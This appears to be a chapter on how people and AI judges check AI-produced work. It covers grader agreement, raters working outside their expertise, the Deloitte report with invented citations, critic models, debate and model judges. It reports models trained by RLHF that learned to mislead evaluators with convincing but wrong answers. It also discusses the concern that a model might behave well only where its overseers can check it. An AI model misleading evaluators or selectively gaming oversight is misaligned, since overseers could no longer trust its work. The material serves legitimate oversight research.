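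*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes a procedure that uses kappa, for companies that want to test an AI system on their own work. At least two practitioners grade each task without knowing who did it, and a third settles disagreements. If kappa for a measure falls below 0.6, the company must revise the rubric and grade again before using that measure in its decision. This is sensible because graders who disagree are often applying different standards. But under this rule the two accountants would pass on the mixed batch and fail on the mostly sound one, so a client who wants to test graders should give them similar amounts of good and bad work.

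### Narrower questions, closer agreement

Graders agree far more when they judge work by answering small factual questions. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, broke down the grading this way at Google DeepMind for 200 professional tasks that require reading drawings, charts and scans. For each task, an expert spent three to eight hours assembling the files, solving the task and writing a rubric. The rubrics average 71 criteria, each stating a value or feature that the deliverable must have.

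Three experts then independently graded one deliverable for each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had made it. Their verdicts on individual criteria matched 99.8% of the time. About 70% of the verdicts were passes, so the graders would have agreed 58% of the time by chance. A version of kappa for several graders, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.996. Singh and colleagues say such agreement is to be expected because the criteria are objective checks. The study also concentrated on the more heavily weighted criteria.

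In the Excel example, the company really ends June $100,000 overdrawn. Any two accountants will agree on whether a workbook shows that figure, but they may well disagree on whether the workbook is good enough to show a bank. So the results don't show that DeepMind hired better experts than OpenAI. MKA's experts also had to decide which facts matter and how much each should count, which is harder, but one expert made those decisions while writing the rubric and another reviewed them. The 99.8% doesn't measure whether other experts would have written the same rubric.

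Some evidence suggests that they wouldn't. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested models on business-school cases. One question asks whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who clashes with its collaborative culture. To check their automated grading, they had three people with experience of grading such cases write their own rubrics and then score the same ten answers. On average, the rubrics had 10.7 criteria, and pairs of rubrics differed in length by 3.6 criteria. Only 14 of the 30 pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. One answer's scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

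Ten answers is a small sample. Still, all three graders could have got these results by applying their own rubrics perfectly, so more careful marking wouldn't necessarily have made their scores agree.

A shared rubric would have helped, but Patel and colleagues acknowledge that grading by checklist misses false or unsupported statements about anything the list leaves out. A report could meet all 71 criteria and still contain an invented lawsuit, and no criterion would require the grader to mark it down.

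A long list can also hide a serious error. MKA's criteria carry weights from 1 to 5, and with the average number of criteria and the average weight, failing one of the most important ones lowers the score by less than 3% of the total. An early mistake often causes others, which lowers the score further, but a workbook with the wrong cash balance could still get over 90%. Patel and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of their criteria on average, but only 49.6% of its answers met every criterion. A client can't tell from either figure whether the missing items mattered.

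The wording of a single criterion can make a similar difference. Ali and colleagues describe a pilot at a global bank in which AI models drafted credit memos. Graders counted a citation as good if the paragraph reflected any part of the cited passage, and the best model reached 88% by that standard. The researchers recommend reporting a stricter version as well. They also measure both the share of necessary points that a memo includes and the share of its sentences that are irrelevant, because a model could include every necessary point by writing down everything.

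I expect a mixed rubric to work best for the Excel model, though the client can reason this out without a rule. An error in either the cash balance or the revenue rule should be enough to fail the workbook, and the accountant should also judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. Graders will agree less on that last question, and their reasons for disagreeing may reveal something the client never decided.

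### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Kappa measures only how much graders agree with one another, so it can be high even when they are all wrong. Suppose the person who writes the rubric also treats signed contracts as cash, and so lists $500,000 as the correct June balance. Every careful grader will then pass the workbooks with this mistake and fail the ones without it, giving a kappa of 1.

The same ambiguity exists without a faulty rubric. Suppose two graders are each right with probability *q* on a pass-or-fail question and their errors are independent. They agree with probability *q*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup>. If they agree 71% of the time, *q* could be either 82% or 18%, because graders who are usually wrong also usually give the same answer, and the verdicts alone don't determine which value is correct. A majority vote among three such graders raises accuracy to 92% in the first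 case and lowers it to 8% in the second.

Accountants are unlikely to have an 18% success rate in general, but that rate is plausible on a task with a trap that most of them fall into. The independence of graders' errors is also doubtful. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes without discussing their programs, and graders with the same training may too.

### Keeping graders attentive

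A client who can't grade the work can't tell directly whether a grader graded it properly. One remedy is to plant questions with known answers. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a simple version. Online participants judged posts about well-being in bundles of 30, and three posts in each bundle told them which answer to select. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed two of the three.

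This catches people who read nothing, but it can miss people who skip only some of the posts. If lucky guesses are rare, someone who skips half the posts has about an even chance of failing at least two checks, and someone who skips a fifth has a 10% chance. The checks also test only whether a person read the post, so a participant with poor judgment can pass all three.

Ali and colleagues propose a harder test for reviewers, in which defects are inserted into the work and the share they catch is measured. A client can do this without being an accountant. For example, the client could take a workbook that somebody has already verified, change a formula so that the total omits one month's costs, and send it to the grader among the real jobs. The measurement is rough unless the client plants many defects. If a grader catches 15 out of 20, the measured catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could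 plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

Duplicate grading, in which two experts check the same work, can estimate how many errors both missed without an answer key. Suppose Ana finds ten errors in a workbook, Ben finds eight, and six are on both lists. Ben found six of Ana's ten, so his catch rate is about 60%. If his eight errors are about 60% of the total, the workbook has about 13. Together they have found 12, so roughly one remains. This estimate is probably too low, because the errors that both of them find tend to be the obvious ones, and the subtle ones may be on neither list.

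Agreement between graders is easy to measure, but paying a bonus for it discourages them from reporting subtle errors, which are what the client most needs to hear about. In a panel of three, a grader who notices such an error might think each of the others has a 30% chance of noticing it. Failing the workbook then gives the grader a 51% chance of agreeing with at least one colleague and earning the bonus. Passing it gives a 91% chance, because the grader loses the bonus only if both colleagues notice the error. A bonus for defects that an adjudicator confirms avoids this problem.

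### Graders who hand the job to an AI model

A grader can also save an hour by giving the files to a chatbot. The best recent figures on this concern crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed them.

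These are shares of researchers who had seen the problem at least once, not of answers. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of workers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Even in the survey of researchers, nine of the 155 respondents said AI had filled in parts of their answers, though nobody had told them not to use it.

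Of the 44 researchers who had found AI-written answers, 31 had found them despite taking precautions, most often warnings and attention checks. A third of the 31 had disabled copying and pasting. The most common signs were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work, each of which 28 researchers mentioned. Workers told nine of the researchers that they had used AI. Seventeen researchers rejected the submissions, but 13 took no action against the workers, and six kept the answers in their data without special treatment.

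Hired experts earn more than crowd workers and have a professional reputation to lose. But a shortcut would also save them more time, since one GDPval comparison takes over an hour. Their cheating could be harder to spot, because a bare "pass" has no writing style that might reveal a model produced it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both require written reasons, which give the client something to examine, although a model can write those too. A short call in which the accountant has to open the workbook and show where the growth rate comes from would be harder to fake.

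A grader's undisclosed use of a chatbot also undermines the other safeguards. Two graders who consult the same chatbot will agree, and may earn a bonus for it. The chatbot may also be the model that built the spreadsheet, in which case the client has paid an accountant to have the model check its own work.

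## Checkers who know less than the worker

An accountant who secretly has a chatbot check a workbook knows enough to check it alone, but in December 2024 Google began asking some of its raters to judge answers in fields they didn't know. The raters worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, and scored answers from Google's Gemini model for truthfulness and other qualities.

Until then, raters could skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new internal guidance, which TechCrunch saw: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if a large part of it was missing, or if the content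 was harmful and required a special consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives a niche cardiology question as an example of a prompt raters could no longer skip. One rater objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the question to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters judge style and format as well as content. It said their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording needn't change Gemini's accuracy, since raters judge only what they understand. This is partly right, because someone with no medical training can tell whether an answer about heart drugs is readable and addresses the question. But a lot depends on what Google does with the notes, which Google didn't explain in its reply.

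Suppose two answers recommend a dose of a heart drug. The first is correct but dense. Three lay raters each give it 3 out of 5 and a cardiologist gives it 5, for an average of 3.5. The second is wrong but very clear, so the lay raters each give it 5 and the cardiologist gives it 1, for an average of 4. The wrong answer ranks higher unless somebody uses the notes to set the lay ratings aside.

Goreja's *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* reports that in 2023 Google began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees, though the writers and teachers among them would not have been much help in checking answers about cardiology. More than 200 contract raters lost their jobs in 2025. The wider problem of raters working outside their expertise seems to have continued. In a survey of 160 American data workers for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87%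 said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A union helped run the survey, and it covered data workers in general, so the figure may not apply to Gemini's raters.

### Five ways to approve bad work

A checker who lacks expertise can go wrong in several ways, and the client of the Excel model could fall into any of them.

| Failure | What the client does |
|---|---|
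| Judging fluency in place of substance | Accepts the growth rate because the note explaining it is clear and confident |
| Checking only the checkable part | Confirms that the columns add up but never considers whether 40% growth is plausible |
| Relying on the worker's own account | Asks the agent whether it tested the cash sheet and accepts "yes" |
| Automation bias | Sends the agent's 21st workbook on unread because the first 20 seemed fine |
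| Not knowing which questions to ask | Never asks whether "revenue" means signed contracts or money received |

Wentworth's argument about ignorant clients mostly concerns the last of these. Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to defer to a usually reliable system, for longer. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its bad advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

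A client who knows less than the agent has an extra reason to defer to it, because the client can count only the errors they notice. If 10% of the agent's workbooks are faulty and the client spots 30% of those, the client will find fault with 3% of all the workbooks, and the agent will seem to be right 97% of the time when it is right 90% of the time.

### Clever outsiders with a search engine

In *GPQA* (2023), David Rein and colleagues measured how far an intelligent outsider falls short of an expert. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Other specialists in each question's field got 65% right, or 74% after allowing for clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. Outsiders who were highly educated in other fields got only 34% right, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question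 on average.

Guessing would get 25% right. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. The outsiders only had to pick the right answer from four options.

The gap between specialists and outsiders is probably smaller on ordinary work, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong. AI models have since overtaken the specialists on these questions, so a specialist checking a model's work on questions this hard may now be in the position the outsiders were in.

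Training can make wrong answers harder to recognise, even if nobody intends it. Many AI companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts they would rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested the effect of RLHF on questions about a long text and on programming problems. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct, and the researchers compared their judgments with the known answers.

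The training made the models' outputs more convincing without making them more correct. With a task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. With a general reward, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. The evaluators also marked more of the wrong arguments as right with 100% confidence. On the programming problems, the trained model's code was harder to read, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

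The researchers also trained models with a reward based on whether the output was actually correct. These models misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the trouble came from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning itself. But this reward needs an oracle, so the remedy isn't available for the work where clients need it most.

More recent comparisons of experts and non-experts are small. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a trial in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification that contained three planted errors. The researchers asked them to identify any problems without saying that some were planted. Only the programmer noticed that an attacker could slip commands into the database. Nobody clearly identified the contradiction between processing data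 immediately and in batches, though the programmer raised a related concern.

The two psychologists and the programmer all noticed something wrong with the plan to monitor people. One of the psychologists described the whole surveillance scheme, including its hidden opt-out, while the programmer treated it as a user-experience problem. This is only an anecdote about three people, but it illustrates how a checker can know less than the worker about most of a job and still know more about some part of it.

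In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists assessed AI answers to questions about research. When asked to compare older and newer studies, a model gave generic contrasts and missed the main advance in method. Five of the specialists worried that plausible but wrong statements would mislead non-experts. The researchers didn't report how non-experts judged the same answers, so this was only a prediction.

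### A book that nobody had written

Several of these failures occurred together in an Australian case. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the system behind its automated welfare penalties worked as intended. Newsday (2025) puts the fee at A$440,000, or about US$290,000.

The final report, dated 4 July 2025, had six footnotes citing specific pages of a book it attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who had written no such book. Another footnote cited an article by Carolyn Adams that doesn't seem to exist, and three gave a wrong title for an article by Terry Carney. The text also attributed two quoted sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's order in a welfare case, but the order contains neither those sentences nor those paragraphs.

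Emails that DEWR later released show that on 1 July, before the department accepted the report, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems. Nine were about broken web links in 11 footnotes, mostly caused by a stray space, and three were about page numbers. The official called these "initial" problems, so other staff may have reviewed the substance.

The same release includes a spreadsheet in which somebody had looked up every reference after the scandal broke. All 11 footnotes with broken links cited real sources. The six footnotes that cited the invented book had no links to break, so checking links had drawn attention to genuine references instead of the false ones.

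Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the book. He had never heard of it, and its title didn't seem to fit the field of Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at the same university. He told the Associated Press that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". He later found up to 20 errors.

Rudge knew Crawford's work well enough to be suspicious of an unfamiliar title. An official without legal training could have found the same error by searching the publisher's catalogue, but would have needed a reason to check that book among well over a hundred references. According to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*, Rudge contacted a newspaper after realising that the report used colleagues' books to support conclusions inconsistent with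 their work. To notice this fault, a checker would have needed to know what the books argue.

Even looking up references is not entirely mechanical. The spreadsheet marks about a third of the final report's references for review, many for small faults such as a misspelt name. It flags three of the five footnotes that cite an ombudsman's report under the same wrong number, but marks the other two as accurate.

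### What the client took on trust

On 22 August 2025, after a journalist asked about the references, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list, and sent a draft press statement. An official replied that the department couldn't approve the statement because it relied on Deloitte's own processes and assertions, but thanked the firm for confirming that the report's content was accurate. Five days later, the journalist asked about the invented quotation in the text. The department then asked for a full review and for Deloitte's "personal assurance" that it would verify the corrections.

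Deloitte's first set of corrections replaced the invented book in all six footnotes with a real chapter that Crawford had written with two others. A checker who asked only whether the new source existed would have passed all six. It is harder to check whether that chapter supports six separate statements that had originally cited different pages of the invented book. The version that the department published that autumn cut the reference list from 141 works to 127 and removed the fictitious ones, according to Jacobs in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*.

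A letter in a second DEWR release describes how Deloitte used AI. DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. On 2 September, it told the Department of Finance that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR complained that nobody had told it the cause.

The final instalment of the fee depended on a report that met "professional quality standards", a much vaguer condition than an acceptance test. DEWR asked for that instalment back, A$97,587.11 or about 22% of the fee, and Deloitte agreed. In October the firm's chief executive apologised in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

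Deloitte and the department both say the findings and recommendations stand. Rudge disagrees, partly because Deloitte hadn't originally disclosed that it used AI for a central part of the analysis. The letters weaken that point a little, since the client knew about the code analysis even if the public didn't. An invented reference also doesn't make a recommendation wrong. But the department had commissioned the review to get an outside opinion on its own system, and Deloitte's own Chief Risk Officer oversaw the checking of the corrections. Having another firm repeat a sample of the code analysis would have been better evidence than a corrected list of references.

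Other clients have accepted similar work. Fortune (2025) describes a 526-page Deloitte report on health care that the government of Newfoundland and Labrador released in May 2025. The report cited invented papers to support its cost-effectiveness analyses, and a local news outlet exposed them only in November. Paoli (2025) notes in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that Britain's accountancy regulator had warned in June 2025 that the largest firms were failing to monitor how AI affected the quality of their audits.

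In a later case, a checker with no expertise could have caught two errors with a calculator. Western Australia paid Deloitte $166,000 for a report on merging universities. According to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, one scenario listed costs of $514 million and $145 million but gave the total as $399 million, which is $260 million too low. Another total was $311 million too high. In November 2026 the state suspended Deloitte from most of its contracts for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

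Expertise also doesn't help if nobody checks the work. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* cites a study in *The Lancet* that found invented references in 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers by early 2026, or about one in 176. Editors and reviewers who knew the field had presumably read many of these papers.

### Pointing out the error

Once Rudge had named the book, anyone could confirm the error by asking its supposed author. A model that criticises the work could give a non-expert the same kind of help. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes a model that reviews another model's program and identifies the input that causes a bug and the faulty line of code. A person then only has to confirm the bug, as with Christiano's reported security holes.

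In an early OpenAI test of the idea, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues gave people summaries of texts along with a model's criticisms of them. An AI model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, some with a subtle flaw included deliberately. With the criticisms, people found about 50% more flaws. But the models could sometimes recognise flaws that they didn't mention in their criticisms, so a lack of criticism wasn't good evidence that a summary was sound.

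In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than the human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

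These results are from old models, but the trade-off remains. Suppose a workbook contains ten errors and the client, working alone, finds two. A critic then sends the client 14 objections, eight real and six mistaken. If the client judges nine in ten objections correctly, they will accept about seven of the real ones and probably at most one of the mistaken ones. If the client can only guess, they will accept about four real objections and three mistaken ones, and may add errors to the workbook by changing things that were right.

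So the critic helps most when it backs an objection with evidence the client can check. If it says the January cash figure includes a contract that the customer will pay in instalments, the client can read the contract. But if it only says that 40% growth is too high for this industry, the client has to judge between two models that both know more about the industry than the client does.

For code, current systems can often supply executable evidence, such as the tests that TestJack writes to expose faulty patches. A reader who doesn't trust the critic can run the test. The reader must still judge whether the task requires the tested behaviour, but that is usually a much smaller question than whether the whole patch is right.

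Leike recognises that the evidence can itself be too complicated to check. If a bug shows up only in an elaborate test case, the reviewer may need another assistant to look for mistakes in the test. He imagines levels of tasks. People can judge tasks at the lowest level alone, tasks at the next level with an assistant trained on the lowest, and so on. Knowing when to trust the assistant is difficult. Leike worries that a model might be better than its overseers at identifying which tasks they can check, and behave well only on those.

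He proposes a way to measure whether an assistant helps evaluators when nobody knows the right answers. Researchers take a model's answer and add a subtle flaw to it. They show each evaluator either the original or the altered version, with or without the assistant, and count how often the evaluators find the flaw. Because the researchers added the flaw themselves, they know it is there even if they can't judge the rest of the answer.

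A member of Leike's audience pointed out that evaluators might learn to detect tampering instead of errors. An assistant might also recognise the kind of flaw a model adds on request. Leike accepted both points. When someone asked whether the planted flaws were easier to find than the ones in the AI's own summaries, he replied that people tend to plant flaws that aren't difficult to find.

### Two debaters and a judge

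A critic may raise mistaken objections that the worker could answer if it had the chance. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than either of them. The debate should narrow to a question small enough for the judge to settle.

In the Excel example, one debater defends the forecast of $500,000 in the bank at the end of June, and the other says the company will be $100,000 overdrawn. The judge asks both for the balance at the end of March, and they say $950,000 and $50,000. For the end of January, they say $1.25 million and $150,000. Since they agree on the opening balance, their disagreement must begin in January. The first counts $1.2 million of income that month, and the second counts $100,000. The judge reads the payment clause in the customer's contract and decides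 in favor of the second debater.

The judge has checked one clause and no formulas. Each question roughly halves the range of months in dispute, so a two-year forecast would need at most five questions to narrow the dispute to a single month. A disagreement about the growth rate won't narrow as neatly, because the judge may still be left with two plausible opinions and no clause to check.

Irving and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for optimism. A judge with limited time can check the certificates that define NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a program can answer with limited memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more.

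Games show where debate gets its extra power. A certificate proving that White can force a win from some position would generally have to cover every possible reply by Black. In a debate, one side plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final board. If White can't force a win, a perfect opponent will find the moves that prevent one. Real models aren't perfect debaters, so we can't use the theorem to predict how well they will do.

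In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue about a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote from it, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. When weaker models acted as judges, their accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

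Debate seems to help less when the judge lacks skill rather than information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on more kinds of questions, with language models as judges. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Debate also worked better than no adviser when the judge couldn't see the relevant text, but the results were mixed when the judge and the debaters had the same information. The client of the Excel model can open every cell, so their situation is closer to the second case.

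*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with people who already had strong opinions about COVID-19. Their accuracy in judging claims was up to about ten percentage points higher after an AI debate than after hearing one AI adviser. This is encouraging, since clients also have opinions before they check an agent's work.

### A false step that neither side can find

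Debate assumes that the honest side can find the error in a bad argument. In 2020, after running debates between people, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how this can fail, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many steps that all look plausible. The honest debater may be sure that one of the steps is false without being able to tell which.

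For example, quick tests can show that a 270-digit RSA number isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. If only one range contains a factor, a random challenge has a one-in-ten chance of picking it. If the challenge picks any other range, the dishonest debater defends a true claim and wins.

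In this case the honest debater could resolve the problem by showing the judge the test for primes. In an argument about economic policy or the safety of an AI system, the honest debater may have no comparable test to show. The judge also can't just believe a debater who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say that about any sound argument that was long enough.

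One reply is to limit what counts as an argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates that the honest side can win with a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent who can use exponentially more. The debaters must write out the argument as explicit steps, each of which the judge could check. The arithmetic in the Excel model would qualify, but an expert's sense of whether 40% growth is plausible probably wouldn't.

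In 2025 the same three researchers published *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which describes a form of debate where the honest side no longer has to find the false step. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

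Suppose the prover offers an argument with 100 steps, all of which must hold. The estimator can't find an error in any step and gives each a 99% probability of holding. If the steps are independent, the probability that they all hold is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion.

The same calculation shows why the method needs another condition. If the estimator had given each step 99.9%, the conclusion would have been about 90% likely. The two estimates differ by less than one percentage point per step, and few debaters or judges could tell which is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove their result only for stable arguments, in which very small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion. An honest prover has to find a stable argument for a true claim, and some true claims may not have one.

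## AI models as judges

A language model was the judge in most of Kenton and colleagues' debates. In everyday use, there is usually no debate, and a single model grades the finished work. A model judge, meaning a language model that grades the output of a model or agent, can grade hundreds of workbooks in the time an accountant needs for a few, so clients have good reason to hope its grading is good enough.

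### What the judge sees and returns

The judge receives the task, the worker's output and usually something to compare the output with, such as a rubric, a reference answer or a rival output. It returns a score, a pass or fail for each criterion, or a preference.

Singh and colleagues built an agent to grade work on MKA, Google DeepMind's set of professional tasks. It runs OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in a sealed environment that contains the deliverable, the original request and the rubric. It can run programs and view images but can't search the web.

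Much of the judge's instruction manual is about not missing things. For a spreadsheet, the judge should look at pictures of the pages, export the figures and read the formulas, because each view leaves something out. A picture can cut off a wide table. A common programming library shows a formula's result as empty if a program wrote the file and no spreadsheet software has calculated it yet, so a careless judge would fail a correct total because it looks missing. For each criterion, the judge writes its reasons, then decides, then lists the files it used.

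The judge never sees the files the worker started from, and it doesn't need them because each criterion includes the expected value and the tolerance. If the rubric for the Excel model lists a June closing balance of $100,000 overdrawn, the judge only has to find that balance in the model and compare. An expert has already done the part that requires understanding the contracts.

The automated grader for GDPval runs on GPT-5. It compares two deliverables as a human expert would, and picks one or declares a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably. Some needed internet access, for example, and three needed programming languages that the grader's environment couldn't run. They publish the grader for convenience but still recommend grading by human experts.

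### Showing the work in both orders

A judge that compares two outputs may favour whichever comes first. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped, and average the answers. Suppose a judge gives forecast A a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The average is 57.5%, a slight preference for A. A judge that always gives the first forecast 80% averages 50%, which is right because its answers depend only on the order and give the client no information about which forecast is better.

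In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between research proposals, and swapping the order of the proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging the results from both orders cancels this bias but doesn't make a model better at judging the proposals. The models most sensitive to order also tended to do worse on the test, even after this averaging.

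People who test judges can make the same mistake. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, found that the item experts preferred came first in 95.6% of the 250 pairs in their pilot, so a program that always chose the first item would have got that score. One that looked for a telltale word in the filenames would have scored 91.2%. After the researchers randomised the order, all five models they tested still got every pair about books, brands and technology right. The experts had also been unanimous on those pairs, so the pairs were probably too easy.

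Judges also respond to formatting. Ballı tests this by showing a judge the same answer twice, once plain and once with a bullet point in front, and asking which is more faithful to the source. Ballı also cites a comparison of five judges in which style was the dominant bias and order had almost no effect. This seems inconsistent with the 25-point order effect in TASTE, but order may matter most when the judge can't otherwise tell the two items apart.

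### Three kinds of work

The table compares how often a judge agrees with an expert to how often two experts agree. The last column gives the judge's improvement over chance as a share of the experts' improvement.

| Test | What the judge decides | Judge and expert | Two experts | Chance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKA | Whether the work meets a factual criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% | 57.6% | 91% |
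| GDPval | Which of two deliverables is better | 65.7% | 70.8% | 55.6% | 66% |
| TASTE, best model | Which of two research proposals is better | 60% | 77% | 50% | 37% |

The five-point gap between GDPval's grader and the experts is larger than it looks, because the experts' agreement is only 15 points above chance and the grader's is ten. The last column is only a rough guide, since the three tests measure agreement in different ways and GDPval's chance figure assumes that graders choose evenly among three answers.

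The order of the rows makes sense, because the judge does worse when it has to supply more of the standard itself. In MKA the rubric contains the answers. In GDPval the judge has to decide what matters in a good deliverable, and so do the experts, which is why they often disagree. In TASTE the judge has to predict whether an idea is worth pursuing before anybody has tried it.

The MKA judge makes errors even on factual criteria. Singh and colleagues compared it with the majority of three experts and found it wrong on 3.8% of criteria. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. Most false passes came from leniency, such as giving credit for a correct figure that appeared in the work when the worker had given a different one as the answer. For example, if the correct overdraft is $100,000, a workbook that reports $500,000 on its summary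 page might still pass because it mentions $100,000 in a side calculation.

With an error on one criterion in 26, the judge would get two or three verdicts wrong on a typical deliverable, because the average rubric has 71 criteria. These errors hardly affect total scores, and the judge's totals had a correlation of 0.97 with the experts'. But the client of the Excel model would care a great deal if one of the wrong verdicts was about the cash balance.

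Giving a judge more information may also help it grade whole deliverables. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) graded GDPval tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and gave it the rubric and the source files. The judge only had to decide whether the AI's work was at least as good as the expert's, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

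### Judging research before anyone does it

In TASTE, judging research proposals was nearly as hard for the experts as for the models. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

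Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussion, the figure was 68%, counting only judgments the researcher was strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that experts agree 77% of the time.

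So the 77% figure comes from experts judging pairs that were chosen because somebody saw a clear difference. Experts may not agree on a verdict for an ordinary pair of proposals, and then it isn't clear what a good judge should say.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. With only 92 pairs, scores between roughly 40% and 60% are hard to distinguish from guessing, and nearly every other model fell in that range. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

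A judge that merely lacked taste would score about 50%, so a score well below that suggests a consistent preference for something the experts ignore or dislike. TASTE suggests this may be how well a proposal answers the question it was written for. Some pairs contain two proposals written for the same question. The researchers told all the judges not to focus on how well each proposal answered it, but the models often did anyway. Based on their written justifications, the question seemed to drive 42% of their choices on these pairs, compared with 5% on pairs written for different questions.

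Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs from different questions. An overall score of 60% would mean it got only about four of the other 18 right. When the researchers hid the question from the models, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 points across models. This shows how a capable model can score below chance, but the sample is small, and nobody has shown that the same habit explains the November scores.

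Showing the models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences helped some models but not others. In their justifications, the models often noted which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like rather than learning what makes a proposal good, which may explain the mixed results.

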